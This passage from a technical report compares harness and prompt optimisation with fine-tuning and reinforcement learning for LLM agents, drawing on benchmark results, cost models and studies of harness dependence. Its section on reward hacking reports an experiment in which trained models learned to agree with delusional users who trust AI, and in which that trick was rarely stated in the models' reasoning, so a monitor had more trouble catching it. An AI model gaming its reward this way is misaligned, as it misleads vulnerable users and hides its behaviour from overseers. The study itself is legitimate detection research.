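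| Cost per run | Extra input tokens, sometimes extra steps | No extra input, but the developer may have to host the model |
| Reuse with another model | Often possible, but needs a new test | Needs new training |
| Reuse in another environment | Good for general habits, poor for specific rules | Uncertain, and scores elsewhere may fall |
| Side effects | End when the harness is removed | Can affect any task |
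| Inspection | A person can read the rules and code | A person has to infer what changed from the model's behaviour |
| Reversal | Delete a single rule | Restore the old weights, which undoes all of the training |
| Access | Ordinary use of the model is enough | Needs the weights or a provider that offers training |

These are tendencies, and the experiments that compare the two methods directly show some exceptions.

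### GEPA against GRPO

The best-known comparison sets GRPO against GEPA, which rewrites a model's prompts and so changes only a small part of a harness. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the following loop:

1. The system attempts a few training tasks with one of the prompts found so far.
2. A language model reads the runs, their scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
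3. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA looks for prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task and favours those that lead on many.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. With this step, scores on four benchmarks rose by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the prompt with the best overall score.

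Agrawal and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA had between 1,839 and 7,051. The scores were:

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (claims to check against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (delegating a task without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
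| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts.

More than 90 percent of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On HotpotQA, the system searches twice, and the original prompt for the second search only asks for a query. The prompt that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini tells the model to look for what the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. This is essentially the same fix that let Qwen3-8B answer the George Litto question. A written instruction can correct such a mistake at once, whereas GRPO gradually makes better queries more likely.

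The methods also received different information. GRPO received a score for each attempt, while GEPA's editing model had access to the whole run and the evaluator's comments. The experiment therefore compares text feedback with numerical scores as much as it compares changing prompts with changing weights. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for GRPO but report a similar result when they trained all the weights.

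Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2 points gained by optimising the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Qwen3-8B's fine-tuned weights cannot be transferred to GPT-4.1 Mini in this way.

### What happens with more training

A later study, in which GEPA's lead developer took part, found that reinforcement learning overtakes GEPA if it runs for long enough. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, again used Qwen3-8B. They tested it on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, and on a hard version of HoVer. The success rates, in percent, were:

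| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Prompts and weights revised in turn | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The CodeIO scores for training come from step 1,100. At 256 attempts per step, reinforcement learning alone had used about 280,000 attempts by that point, almost 12 times as many as GRPO had in the earlier study. The training algorithm and the tasks also differed, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the different results. But both results are consistent with prompts improving quickly and then levelling off, while weights improve more slowly but eventually improve more.

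A synthetic test supports this explanation. The model had to find a path through a graph and almost never succeeded at first. With reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps, as expected when nearly every group of attempts contains only failures. When GEPA also revised the prompts, the reward began to rise after about 50 steps, because written feedback showed where each path had gone wrong.

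In mathematics, training the weights raised the success rate from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, and revising the prompts added almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues think the prompts helped so little partly because the model they trained for mathematics was worse at following instructions.

The evidence on agents is less uniform. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that adding GRPO raised the overall average under every method of reusing past experience in the prompt. On software problems from SWE-bench, both GRPO and SDPO, a self-distillation method, left fewer attempts unfinished. GRPO also raised the success rate, but with SDPO the agent submitted more wrong solutions and its success rate fell.

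### Objections to GEPA's efficiency

GEPA needs enough attempts to test its revisions. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that with a small budget, GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with the main model tested. With four times the budget, this happened in only 5 percent of runs. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that with 64 attempts in ALFWorld, GEPA-style revision of the whole prompt left the success rate unchanged at 64.2 percent, although revising only the control rules helped.

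Some of GEPA's gains come from learning the answer format that the scorer accepts. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt required exact values instead of decimals, and nothing after the reasoning except the final answer. This helps if a program needs that format, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might give a different gain.

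None of these experiments compares a complete harness with fine-tuning on the same tasks, with the same feedback and computing budget. GEPA leaves out tools, action checks and interventions, so a complete harness may well achieve more than GEPA's scores show. Reinforcement learning can evidently also achieve more than it did in 24,000 attempts.

### A tool-trained model and its untrained base

Xu and colleagues offer a comparison with a complete harness. The company Salesforce trained xLAM-2-32B from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to use tools, with training scenarios related to τ-bench. Xu and colleagues ran both models with and without Life-Harness (success rates in percent):

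| Environment | Base | Base with harness | Tool-trained | Tool-trained with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 33.3 | 51.7 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| Retail | 53.3 | 64.2 | 62.5 | 70.8 |
| Telecom | 45.0 | 79.2 | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| ALFWorld | 70.6 | 92.7 | 37.6 | 91.7 |
| WebShop | 36.5 | 46.5 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
| OS | 36.8 | 45.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 |
| DBBench | 55.3 | 69.3 | 5.3 | 35.7 |

Across τ-bench's two domains, airline and retail, the base model with the harness averaged 57.9 percent, 7.5 points more than the tool-trained model without it. The tool-trained model with the harness averaged 70.4 percent. Training alone raised the base model's average by 7.1 points and the harness alone raised it by 14.6. Combining them raised it by 27.1 points, more than the 21.7-point sum of their separate gains.

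The 7.5-point lead is weak evidence that a harness beats training. Almost all of it comes from the airline domain, where the difference is eight of 60 runs, covering only 20 tasks. In retail, the difference is two of 120 runs.

With the harness, the base model did much better than the tool-trained model in telecom, OS and DBBench. The harness added 34 points to the base model's telecom score but fewer than seven to the tool-trained model's. The tool-trained model may have become less responsive to written advice.

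On DBBench, the tool-trained model solved 5.3 percent of the tasks, while its base model solved 55.3 percent. Life-Harness raised the tool-trained model's score to 35.7 percent. Since the harness repairs malformed calls and answers in DBBench, part of the loss probably came from how the model expressed its actions. But even with those repairs, it did far worse than its base.

This is an imperfect comparison of the two methods. GPT-5.5 built each harness from training tasks in the same environment where Xu and colleagues then tested it. Salesforce's training covered general tool use and τ-bench-like conversations, so the DBBench result doesn't show what fine-tuning on DBBench itself would achieve. The amounts of data and computing also differed.

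Smaller and larger models in the same tables are a counterexample. In retail, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 7.5 percent of runs without the harness and 6.7 percent with it. The tool-trained Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a model of the same size from the same family, succeeded in 60.8 percent without any harness. The 70-billion-parameter models show nearly the same gap. Training therefore improved these models' success in retail in a way the harness did not. In ALFWorld, however, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 82.6 percent of tasks with the harness, while the smaller tool-trained model made little use of it.

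### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

When training on one task makes a model worse at others, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The tool-trained model's DBBench score looks like an example. One way to measure how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $\pi_{\text{train}}$ that it now gives to each possible output $y$ and the probabilities $\pi_{\text{base}}$ that it gave before:

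$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{train}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.37 if a model that used to choose between two words with equal probability now chooses one of them 90 percent of the time. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger divergences accompanied more forgetting. In their own experiments, revising prompts alongside the weights reduced the divergence by up to 70 percent at the same performance, because the prompts held some of what the weights would otherwise have had to learn.

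Training can also make later training less effective. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then trained it on HoVer-hard. Its success rate fell to almost zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test, although the original model learned the task normally. After training on physics, the model still learned HoVer-hard, reaching 19.9 percent. In another experiment, a model trained first on HoVer and then on CodeIO improved on CodeIO only from 18.5 to 21.1 percent in 200 steps.

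This matters to a developer whose environment changes every few months. Fine-tuning again from the original weights avoids the problem but requires repeating the earlier training. Removing a harness, by contrast, restores the original model exactly, even if the harness caused harm while in use.

### Finding and removing what the model has learned

Both methods can lead a model to exploit a faulty score. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately rewarded bad behaviour and compared the results of GEPA and reinforcement learning. In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered users who asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and a reasonable answer if the user was sceptical.

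GEPA's prompts described the trick in plain language. After reinforcement learning, the model treated the two groups differently, but its written reasoning rarely explained why. Across three such tests, a language model checking for cheating detected it more reliably in GEPA's prompts than in the trained models' reasoning.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the offending instructions. Cheating decreased and performance on the intended task improved, with no new training. Trained weights contain no sentences to delete, so the usual options are to correct the reward and train again or to return to the old weights.

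The tests favoured prompts in some respects. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, so the trained model had little need to mention them. In most GEPA runs, they explicitly asked the editing model to look for such tricks, and the model that cleaned the prompts was told which trick to remove. In a real environment, a developer might not know what to look for. A hurried reader can also miss a bad rule in a long prompt or thousands of lines of harness code.

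These experiments support GEPA's claim to efficiency, because reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls to stop improving.

### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

A common argument for training is that it can give a model new abilities, while a harness can only bring out existing ones. This is disputed for reinforcement learning. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models succeeded more often in a single attempt, but their advantage shrank or reversed when the models were allowed many attempts. This suggests that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Kim and colleagues summarise the debate and apply the same test to harnesses.

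An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model solves half of a set of tasks 10 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80 percent and lowers the second to zero:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

GRPO's way of learning makes such a result plausible. When a model succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 8 percent of the time. Harder tasks therefore seldom contribute to training, while easier ones keep changing the weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains on harder problems. They also found that adjusting the number of attempts per problem improved learning on the hard ones, so at least part of the limitation comes from how developers run the training.

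Other researchers question the measurement or its scope. With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right numerical answer through wrong reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning and found that reinforcement learning did broaden coverage. Zhai and colleagues (2026) found broader coverage when models learned to use tools, which is closer to what agents do. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that the outcome depended on the model's original training data and the difficulty of the reinforcement learning tasks.

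The replies make it hard to defend a general claim that reinforcement learning cannot expand a model's abilities, but they don't show that it usually does. A developer can check whether training has expanded a particular model's abilities by running the hard tasks many times before and after training, and can test a harness the same way.

The dispute is about learning from the model's own attempts. Supervised training and distillation use solutions from outside the model, so they can help even with tasks the model never solves. They are the more promising choice for such tasks if a person or a stronger model can supply the solutions.

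### Making a small model replace a costly one

Developers often fine-tune a small model so that they can stop paying for a large one. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, tried to reach the same goal with a harness. They chose seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and approving equipment budgets, and three small models. An editing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised the harness for each pairing of task and small model, using 20 percent of the examples to find improvements and another 20 percent to choose a version. Held-out examples gave these averages:

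| Model and harness | Success (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, generic | 89.7 | $1.735 |
| Gemma 4 26B, generic | 31.4 | $0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B, adapted | 80.2 | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, generic | 26.9 | $0.085 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, adapted | 74.8 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, generic | 9.5 | $0.110 |
| Ministral 3 8B, adapted | 25.0 | $0.099 |

Sixteen of the 21 pairings improved significantly, and seven closed the gap to Gemini. In the budget task, the new harness gave Gemma a fixed plan, hid unnecessary tools and stopped it from sending the same message twice. Gemma's success rate rose from 75.0 to 98.3 percent, slightly above Gemini's 97.3, at 8 percent of the cost.

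Results varied widely around these averages. Even with adapted harnesses, Gemma solved only 46 percent of the website-management tasks, compared with Gemini's 77 percent. Ministral, the weakest model, made no progress on four of the seven tasks. Gemini used only the generic harness, so a better one might have widened its lead.

The method worked best when all examples followed the same procedure. When Yang, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of workflows in two tasks, average success fell from 89.1 percent with the least variety to 68.0 percent with the most. They also concluded that the harness must be adapted again for each small model, because the models fail in different ways. This qualifies Life-Harness's success with 17 other models. Rules about an environment may transfer well, but a fix for one model's malformed calls may be useless for another.

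The reported one-off cost is $20 per pairing, which the savings recover after an average of 13 runs. However, the researchers ran each search three times and kept the best result, so the actual cost was $60. Almost half of Gemini's average cost also comes from a single task, monitoring stock levels. In the budget task, Gemma saves only 20 cents per run, so recovering $60 takes about 300 runs. That is still a small number for a company that processes such requests every day.

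The study shows that a harness can sometimes make an expensive model unnecessary. It did not include fine-tuned versions of the small models, so it does not show that a harness does this better than fine-tuning.

### When a training run pays for itself

A harness usually adds text to every model call, while fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense. Let $T$ be the cost of training, $H$ the cost of building the harness, and $c_H$ and $c_T$ the costs per task with each method. If both solve equally many tasks and the trained model is cheaper to run, training pays for itself after

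$$N = \frac{T - H}{c_H - c_T}$$

tasks. In Tiwari and colleagues' CodeIO experiment, a step of reinforcement learning took 163 seconds, so 1,100 steps took about 50 hours. Suppose that such a run needs eight processors rented at $3 an hour each. It then costs about $1,200. Suppose also that the harness costs $60 to build and adds 2,000 tokens to each of 20 calls per task, or 40,000 tokens in total. The result depends mostly on the price of input tokens:

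| Price per million extra input tokens | Extra cost per task | Tasks until training pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.004 | 285,000 |
| $0.20 | $0.008 | 142,500 |
| $2.00 | $0.08 | 14,250 |

The middle row also describes a $2.00 model whose provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has recently processed. Most of a harness's text qualifies for this discount because it is the same in every call. At 500 tasks a day, the break-even point comes after about four weeks in the last row and more than 18 months in the first. After 18 months, the developer will probably want a newer model and have to train again.

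Hosting can change the result. If the trained model needs its own processor at $3 an hour, that costs $72 a day, or 14 cents per task at 500 tasks a day. This is more than the harness's extra text costs in any row, so at that volume training would never pay for itself compared with using a provider's shared model. A developer who would host the model anyway can ignore this expense.

Better instructions can also save tokens. In the mathematics test, GEPA's prompt shortened the average output from 1,104 to 727 tokens. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the saving pays for about 1,500 extra input tokens per call.

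A small difference in success rate can matter more than all of these costs. If each failure costs $5 because a person has to take over, raising the success rate by one percentage point saves 5 cents per task. In the first row, a trained model that succeeds one point more often would pay for itself after about 21,000 tasks instead of 285,000. If the harness succeeds one point more often, the training never pays for itself.

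### A decision procedure

1. If the weights are unavailable and the provider offers no training, improve the harness or switch models.
2. Otherwise, still repair the harness first. The runs cost little to inspect, and training on runs with a broken interface may teach the model to work around faults that a few lines of code would remove.
3. Turn to the model only when the failed runs point to a lack of capability, and test a stronger one in the same harness first. Its extra cost per task may be lower than the cost of training and maintaining a special model.
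4. If training still looks worthwhile, choose the method according to the failures. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that the model sometimes solves and a program can score reliably. For tasks it almost never solves, start with supervised training or distillation from good examples.
5. Calculate the break-even point with the expected number of tasks before the model or the environment changes. Include hosting, failed runs and the cost of repeating the training.
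6. Start with a small training run. Compare the original and trained models, each with and without the harness, on the same held-out tasks. Also test unrelated tasks that the model must still be able to do.
7. Keep the original weights, and keep coded checks on actions that are hard to undo.

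## Training a model and its harness together

Training and a harness can reinforce each other without anyone planning it, as they did when Salesforce's tool-trained model ran with Life-Harness on the airline and retail tasks. A developer who plans the combination can train the model to follow a fixed harness, alternate between revising the harness and updating the weights, or freeze the model that solves the task and train a small model to do part of the harness's work.

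### Teaching a model the rules of its harness

A recorded run contains the agent's actions but not the harness's own bookkeeping, such as which steps are outstanding and whether the agent may finish. A model trained on the recordings has to guess these from the actions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Policy Distillation*, add the missing bookkeeping to the training data. Their method, HPD, works as follows:

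1. Replay. The harness goes through a successful recorded run again, using the recorded tool results, and pauses before each call to the model.
2. Write out the state. At each pause, a program writes a control document that lists the completed and outstanding steps, the calls that are now possible, and whether the agent may give its final answer. Some of this comes from the recording's next step, so the document partly gives away the right action.
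3. Propose. The untrained model receives its normal input plus the document and proposes two actions.
4. Verify. The harness keeps a proposal only if it is allowed and matches the recorded action in its tools, its arguments and the decision to continue or finish.
5. Train. The model learns to produce the verified action from its normal input alone. It also practises choosing the action with the document in view, and writing the document from the normal input.

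After training, the model works in the original harness without the document.

In the paper's example, the harness requires the call `lookup(item_id=42)` before a final answer, and the recorded result is 7. The first control document reads "lookup=pending; final=blocked". If the model proposes both the lookup and an immediate answer, the check accepts only the lookup. The replay then supplies the 7, and the next document reads "lookup=complete; final=ready". The check now accepts an answer but rejects a second lookup. The list of tools is the same before and after the lookup, so the model has to learn from the conversation whether the lookup is complete.

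Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,703 tasks from TRAJECT-Bench, a test of multi-step tool use, and tested it on 583 others in a harness called Pi. A run succeeds if the agent completes the required steps, ends properly and gives one answer that overlaps enough with the reference answer. The results, in percent, were:

| Training | Successful runs | Runs that followed the harness's rules |
|---|---|---|
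| None | 3.1 | 19.9 |
| Supervised, on the recorded actions | 2.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO | 3.4 | 20.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| HPD, actions only | 20.6 | 43.7 |
| HPD, complete | 23.0 | 49.2 |

In on-policy distillation, a larger model (here one with 32 billion parameters) corrects the smaller one on runs that the smaller one produces itself.

Supervised training nearly tripled the share of runs that followed the rules, but the answers' average overlap with the reference fell from 26.8 to 2.4 percent. The supervised model predicted the rest of an action about as well as the HPD model when given the correct beginning, but when each had to write the whole action, 7.4 percent of the supervised model's actions were valid, compared with 81.5 percent of the HPD model's. GRPO had few successes to learn from. Every method also used the same optimisation settings, which may not have suited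 them all equally.

HPD's advantage looks reliable. Five further training runs averaged 22.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On 92 Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tasks outside its training data, the model trained with HPD solved 20 in the same harness, while the untrained model and the actions-only version solved 12 each.

The trained model's low overall score matters more to a developer. It still failed 449 of the 583 tasks, and about half of its runs broke the harness's rules. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no training for the harness, scored 22.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B scored 19.9 percent after a shorter course of HPD. If stronger models do no better, many of the failures probably come from hard tasks, strict scoring or the harness itself, and teaching the rules more thoroughly would not remove them. The comparison also doesn't test whether showing a frozen model the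 harness's list of outstanding steps during the run would help without further training.

HPD therefore makes most sense for a stable harness that the developer cannot change, or for one whose rules would fill much of every input. It needs thousands of successful recordings, and each new harness needs its own replay program, verifier and trained adapter. Still, the method raised success by 9 to 18 points in three other harnesses.

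### Revising the harness and the weights in turn

*HarnessX* argues for changing both the model and its harness, because a frozen model may be unable to use the tools that a better harness offers, and a model trained in a fixed harness never practises with tools that the harness lacks.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, alternate between the two over three rounds. GPT-5.5 reads failed runs and writes new versions of the harness's planning, action and memory code. The system tests these versions on growing sets of tasks and keeps two. It then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each survivor on the successful runs from those tests, so the training needs no additional runs. With Qwen3-4B, the final scores on ToolHop, whose questions need a chain of tool calls, and SearchQA, whose questions need several documents, were:

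| What changed | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Weights only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Harness only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Changing the harness alone improved results more than supervised training alone did. On ToolHop the two gains overlap, since they add up to 14.9 points separately but doing both gained 11.8. Reinforcement learning with GRPO in an unchanged harness scored 49.7 on ToolHop, almost as high as changing the harness, but it needed more runs than HarnessForge.

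To find out whether the harness and weights had adapted to each other, Chen, Lv and colleagues also combined harnesses and policies (the trained weights) from different rounds. They used API-Bank, where the percentages imply 114 test tasks:

| Harness | Policy | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 69.3 | 79 |
| Final | Earlier rounds, average | 71.9 | 82 |
| Earlier rounds, average | Final | 71.1 | 81 |
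| Final | Final | 77.2 | 88 |

The matched final pair of model and harness solved six or seven more of the 114 tasks than the mismatched combinations did. We would expect this if the model and harness had become specialised to each other, but a difference this small could partly be chance. The result also means that a developer who later edits the harness may lose much of what the training achieved.

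HarnessX shares runs more fully between the two kinds of learning, as its editing model uses them to improve the harness and GRPO uses them to train the model. Each GRPO group contains attempts at one task from several recent versions of the harness. If an attempt with an old version fails and one with a new search procedure succeeds, training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The calculation for each attempt uses the input built by the harness version that ran it, so the versions can have different tools.

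In HarnessX, training Qwen3.5-9B together with its harness gave a best score of 41.7 percent on GAIA, a test of multi-step research, compared with 37.4 percent when only the harness evolved. On WebShop, the score rose from 49 to 54 percent. In the last round, the gains were 3.4 points on GAIA and 4 on WebShop. This evidence is weaker than HarnessForge's because HarnessX measured success on the same 100 or so tasks it used for training, and the weights may have absorbed details of those tasks. HarnessX also didn't compare joint training with training the model alone.

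Joint training is worth trying when the developer controls the weights and further changes to the harness no longer improve results on development tasks. Reusing existing runs reduces the number of new ones needed. Supervised training is a sensible starting point, because replacing it with GRPO in HarnessForge raised the ToolHop score only from 50.8 to 52.3 but increased the number of runs from 12,000 to 45,600.

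### Training a small model to run or edit the harness

The weights of the strongest commercial models are not available for this kind of training, but a developer can still train a second, much smaller model that works between the solver and the environment. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 0.8 billion parameters for two jobs. Before each step, the small model decides which earlier parts of the run to show the solver in full, which to shorten and which to leave out, and it lists unresolved problems at the top. After the solver proposes an action, the small model either lets it through or rejects it with a reason, evidence from the run and a suggestion. It can reject an action only if it has such evidence.

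In one software task, the solver had spent more than ten turns simulating the logic of a function without running the code it had changed. The small model rejected the next simulation and suggested testing the real code, which the solver then did.

The training data came from successful runs on SWE-bench problems. Compared with the harness Terminus 2, the results were:

| Solver | Benchmark | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Solver's input tokens |
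|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.3 | 33.7 | −47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.6 | 60.2 | −23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 53.9 | 53.9 | −89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0 | 65.2 | −27% |

On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the gains amount to three tasks for Qwen and one for Opus. HarnessBridge mainly saves money, and it does so with solvers that were not used in its training. The small model needed that training, because an untrained model of the same size in the same role lowered Qwen's Terminal-Bench score to 24.7 percent. HarnessBridge's mistaken rejections can also do harm. In a preliminary test on SWE-bench Verified, 56.7 percent of the problems were solved with a strict setting and 61.5 percent with a tolerant one.

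*Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) instead trains a model to edit the harness for each task before the run begins. The method starts from a finished Meta-Harness search and summarises its successful and unsuccessful edits in a playbook. The editor, a 9-billion-parameter model, reads the task, the playbook and the best harness found, then writes one patch. During training, GRPO compares several patches for the same task, rewarding each according to how well the frozen solver does with it. After training, if a patch does not apply, the solver gets the unpatched harness.

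On SWE-smith-MR, a set of software problems, patching raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.7 to 64.0 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 70.7 to 88.0 percent, compared with using the same harness for every task. Gemini also took 8.7 steps per problem instead of 23.1. The 50 test problems came from the same 25 code repositories as the training problems, so the editor could learn habits that suit a particular repository. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the tasks have less in common, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 50.5 to 55.5 percent, a gain of about two of the 44 tasks.

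With Haiku as the solver, the untrained editor scored 50.0 percent with the playbook, and a trained editor scored 49.3 percent without it. Training the editor and giving it the playbook raised the score to 64.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.3 percent as an untrained editor with the playbook. A developer who already has the records of a harness search should therefore try a strong untrained editor first, and train a small one only if there are enough tasks to justify the training. The costs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report exclude the original search, the training and the call to the editor.

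### How a trained model comes to depend on its harness

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, isolated this dependence in MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-2B in one harness and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations. The model's success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent, even though the information, the possible actions and the best decisions stayed the same.

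Their analysis splits an agent's return $J$ into two parts:

$$J = C - M$$

The ceiling $C$ is the best return any policy could achieve in the harness, and the mismatch $M$ is what this policy loses through suboptimal decisions. The return includes a penalty for departing from the original model, so it can be negative. The return, $C - M$, was $0.438 - 0.015 = 0.423$ with the original order of fields and $0.438 - 0.484 = -0.046$ with the reversed order. The ceiling was the same for both orders, so the whole drop in return came from the mismatch.

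Training in a fixed harness can change only $M$, while a new harness can change both terms. Someone who selects harnesses by testing them with a frozen model may therefore reject one that would be better after training. Mu and colleagues added an action that makes two clicks at once, which raised the ceiling slightly but initially lowered the trained model's success. After equal further training, the agent with the new action did better than the one kept in the old harness. HarnessForge selects each round's harnesses with the previous round's weights, so it may reject some too early.

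*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaced the ALFWorld command "go to" with "navigate to". Agents trained on recorded runs kept using the old command even after repeated messages that it was invalid, while untrained agents almost never used outdated names.

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, found that supervised training on runs from one harness could reduce success in another to nearly zero. Training on runs from three harnesses largely avoided this collapse in a fourth. They also tested harness rehearsal, in which the instructions spell out every operation, such as listing a folder and then creating a file named after its first entry, so the model practises the harness's format without having to solve anything. On multi-turn function calls, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 percent after training on task solutions from other harnesses, 32.5 percent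 after rehearsal in the target harness, and 58.8 percent after both. Reinforcement learning in a single harness did not substantially lower scores in others, so it is the safer choice if the harness may change.

Training on varied formats doesn't always protect a model. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models of 30 to 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, and each did worse in at least one harness it had not been trained in. One fell from 49.7 percent in the OpenHands harness to 20.4 in mini-swe-agent. Another, trained on many formats, scored 50.8 percent in Claude Code but only 26.2 in OpenCode and 15.6 in mini-swe-agent. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues may have had a better result because their harnesses often differed mainly in how the model writes an action, while coding harnesses also differ in their tools, prompts and handling of long inputs. The harness itself may also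 account for part of each drop, since untrained models' scores vary across harnesses too. On one medical benchmark, untrained Qwen3-4B ranged from about 4 to 36 percent.

### Models trained by a company for its own harness

A fairer test compares a trained model with its untrained counterpart in both harnesses. *LEGO-RL* (2026) does this for KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, whose developers report its results in Claude Code. In that harness, it solved 66.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 3.4 points more than the untuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In OpenHands SDK, its score was about the same, at 67.0 percent, but it no longer had an advantage over the untuned model, which scored 0.4 points higher.

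There is less evidence on the largest companies' models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested whether GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could complete much longer tasks in their makers' own harnesses than in METR's, and found no large difference for either model (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). However, its versions of the makers' harnesses were still rough, it did not test the variant of GPT-5 made for Codex, and both models are now old. OpenAI warns that a standard harness can understate what a model can do, and reports that GPT-5.5 does better in long cybersecurity exercises when the harness summarises earlier work. The improvement could come from how OpenAI trained the model or from the length of the tasks.

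A strong dependence is thus well documented for small and medium-sized open models after supervised training, and much less so for frontier models.

### Which rules to keep out of the weights

Training a model to follow a rule shortens the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee compliance the way a coded check does. An airline that trains a model on its booking policy should therefore keep its coded check on travel certificates.

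Training also makes the rule harder to change. If the airline began to allow two certificates, the trained model might keep telling customers they can use only one, even after a developer updated the tool description and the check. The action layer can translate an outdated command such as "go to", but it cannot correct a booking the model never proposes.

Training is better suited to things that seldom change, such as the format of calls and the usual order of steps. Prices, limits and permissions belong in the harness. The training data should include runs with different values for them, so that the model learns to read the current value instead of repeating an old one.
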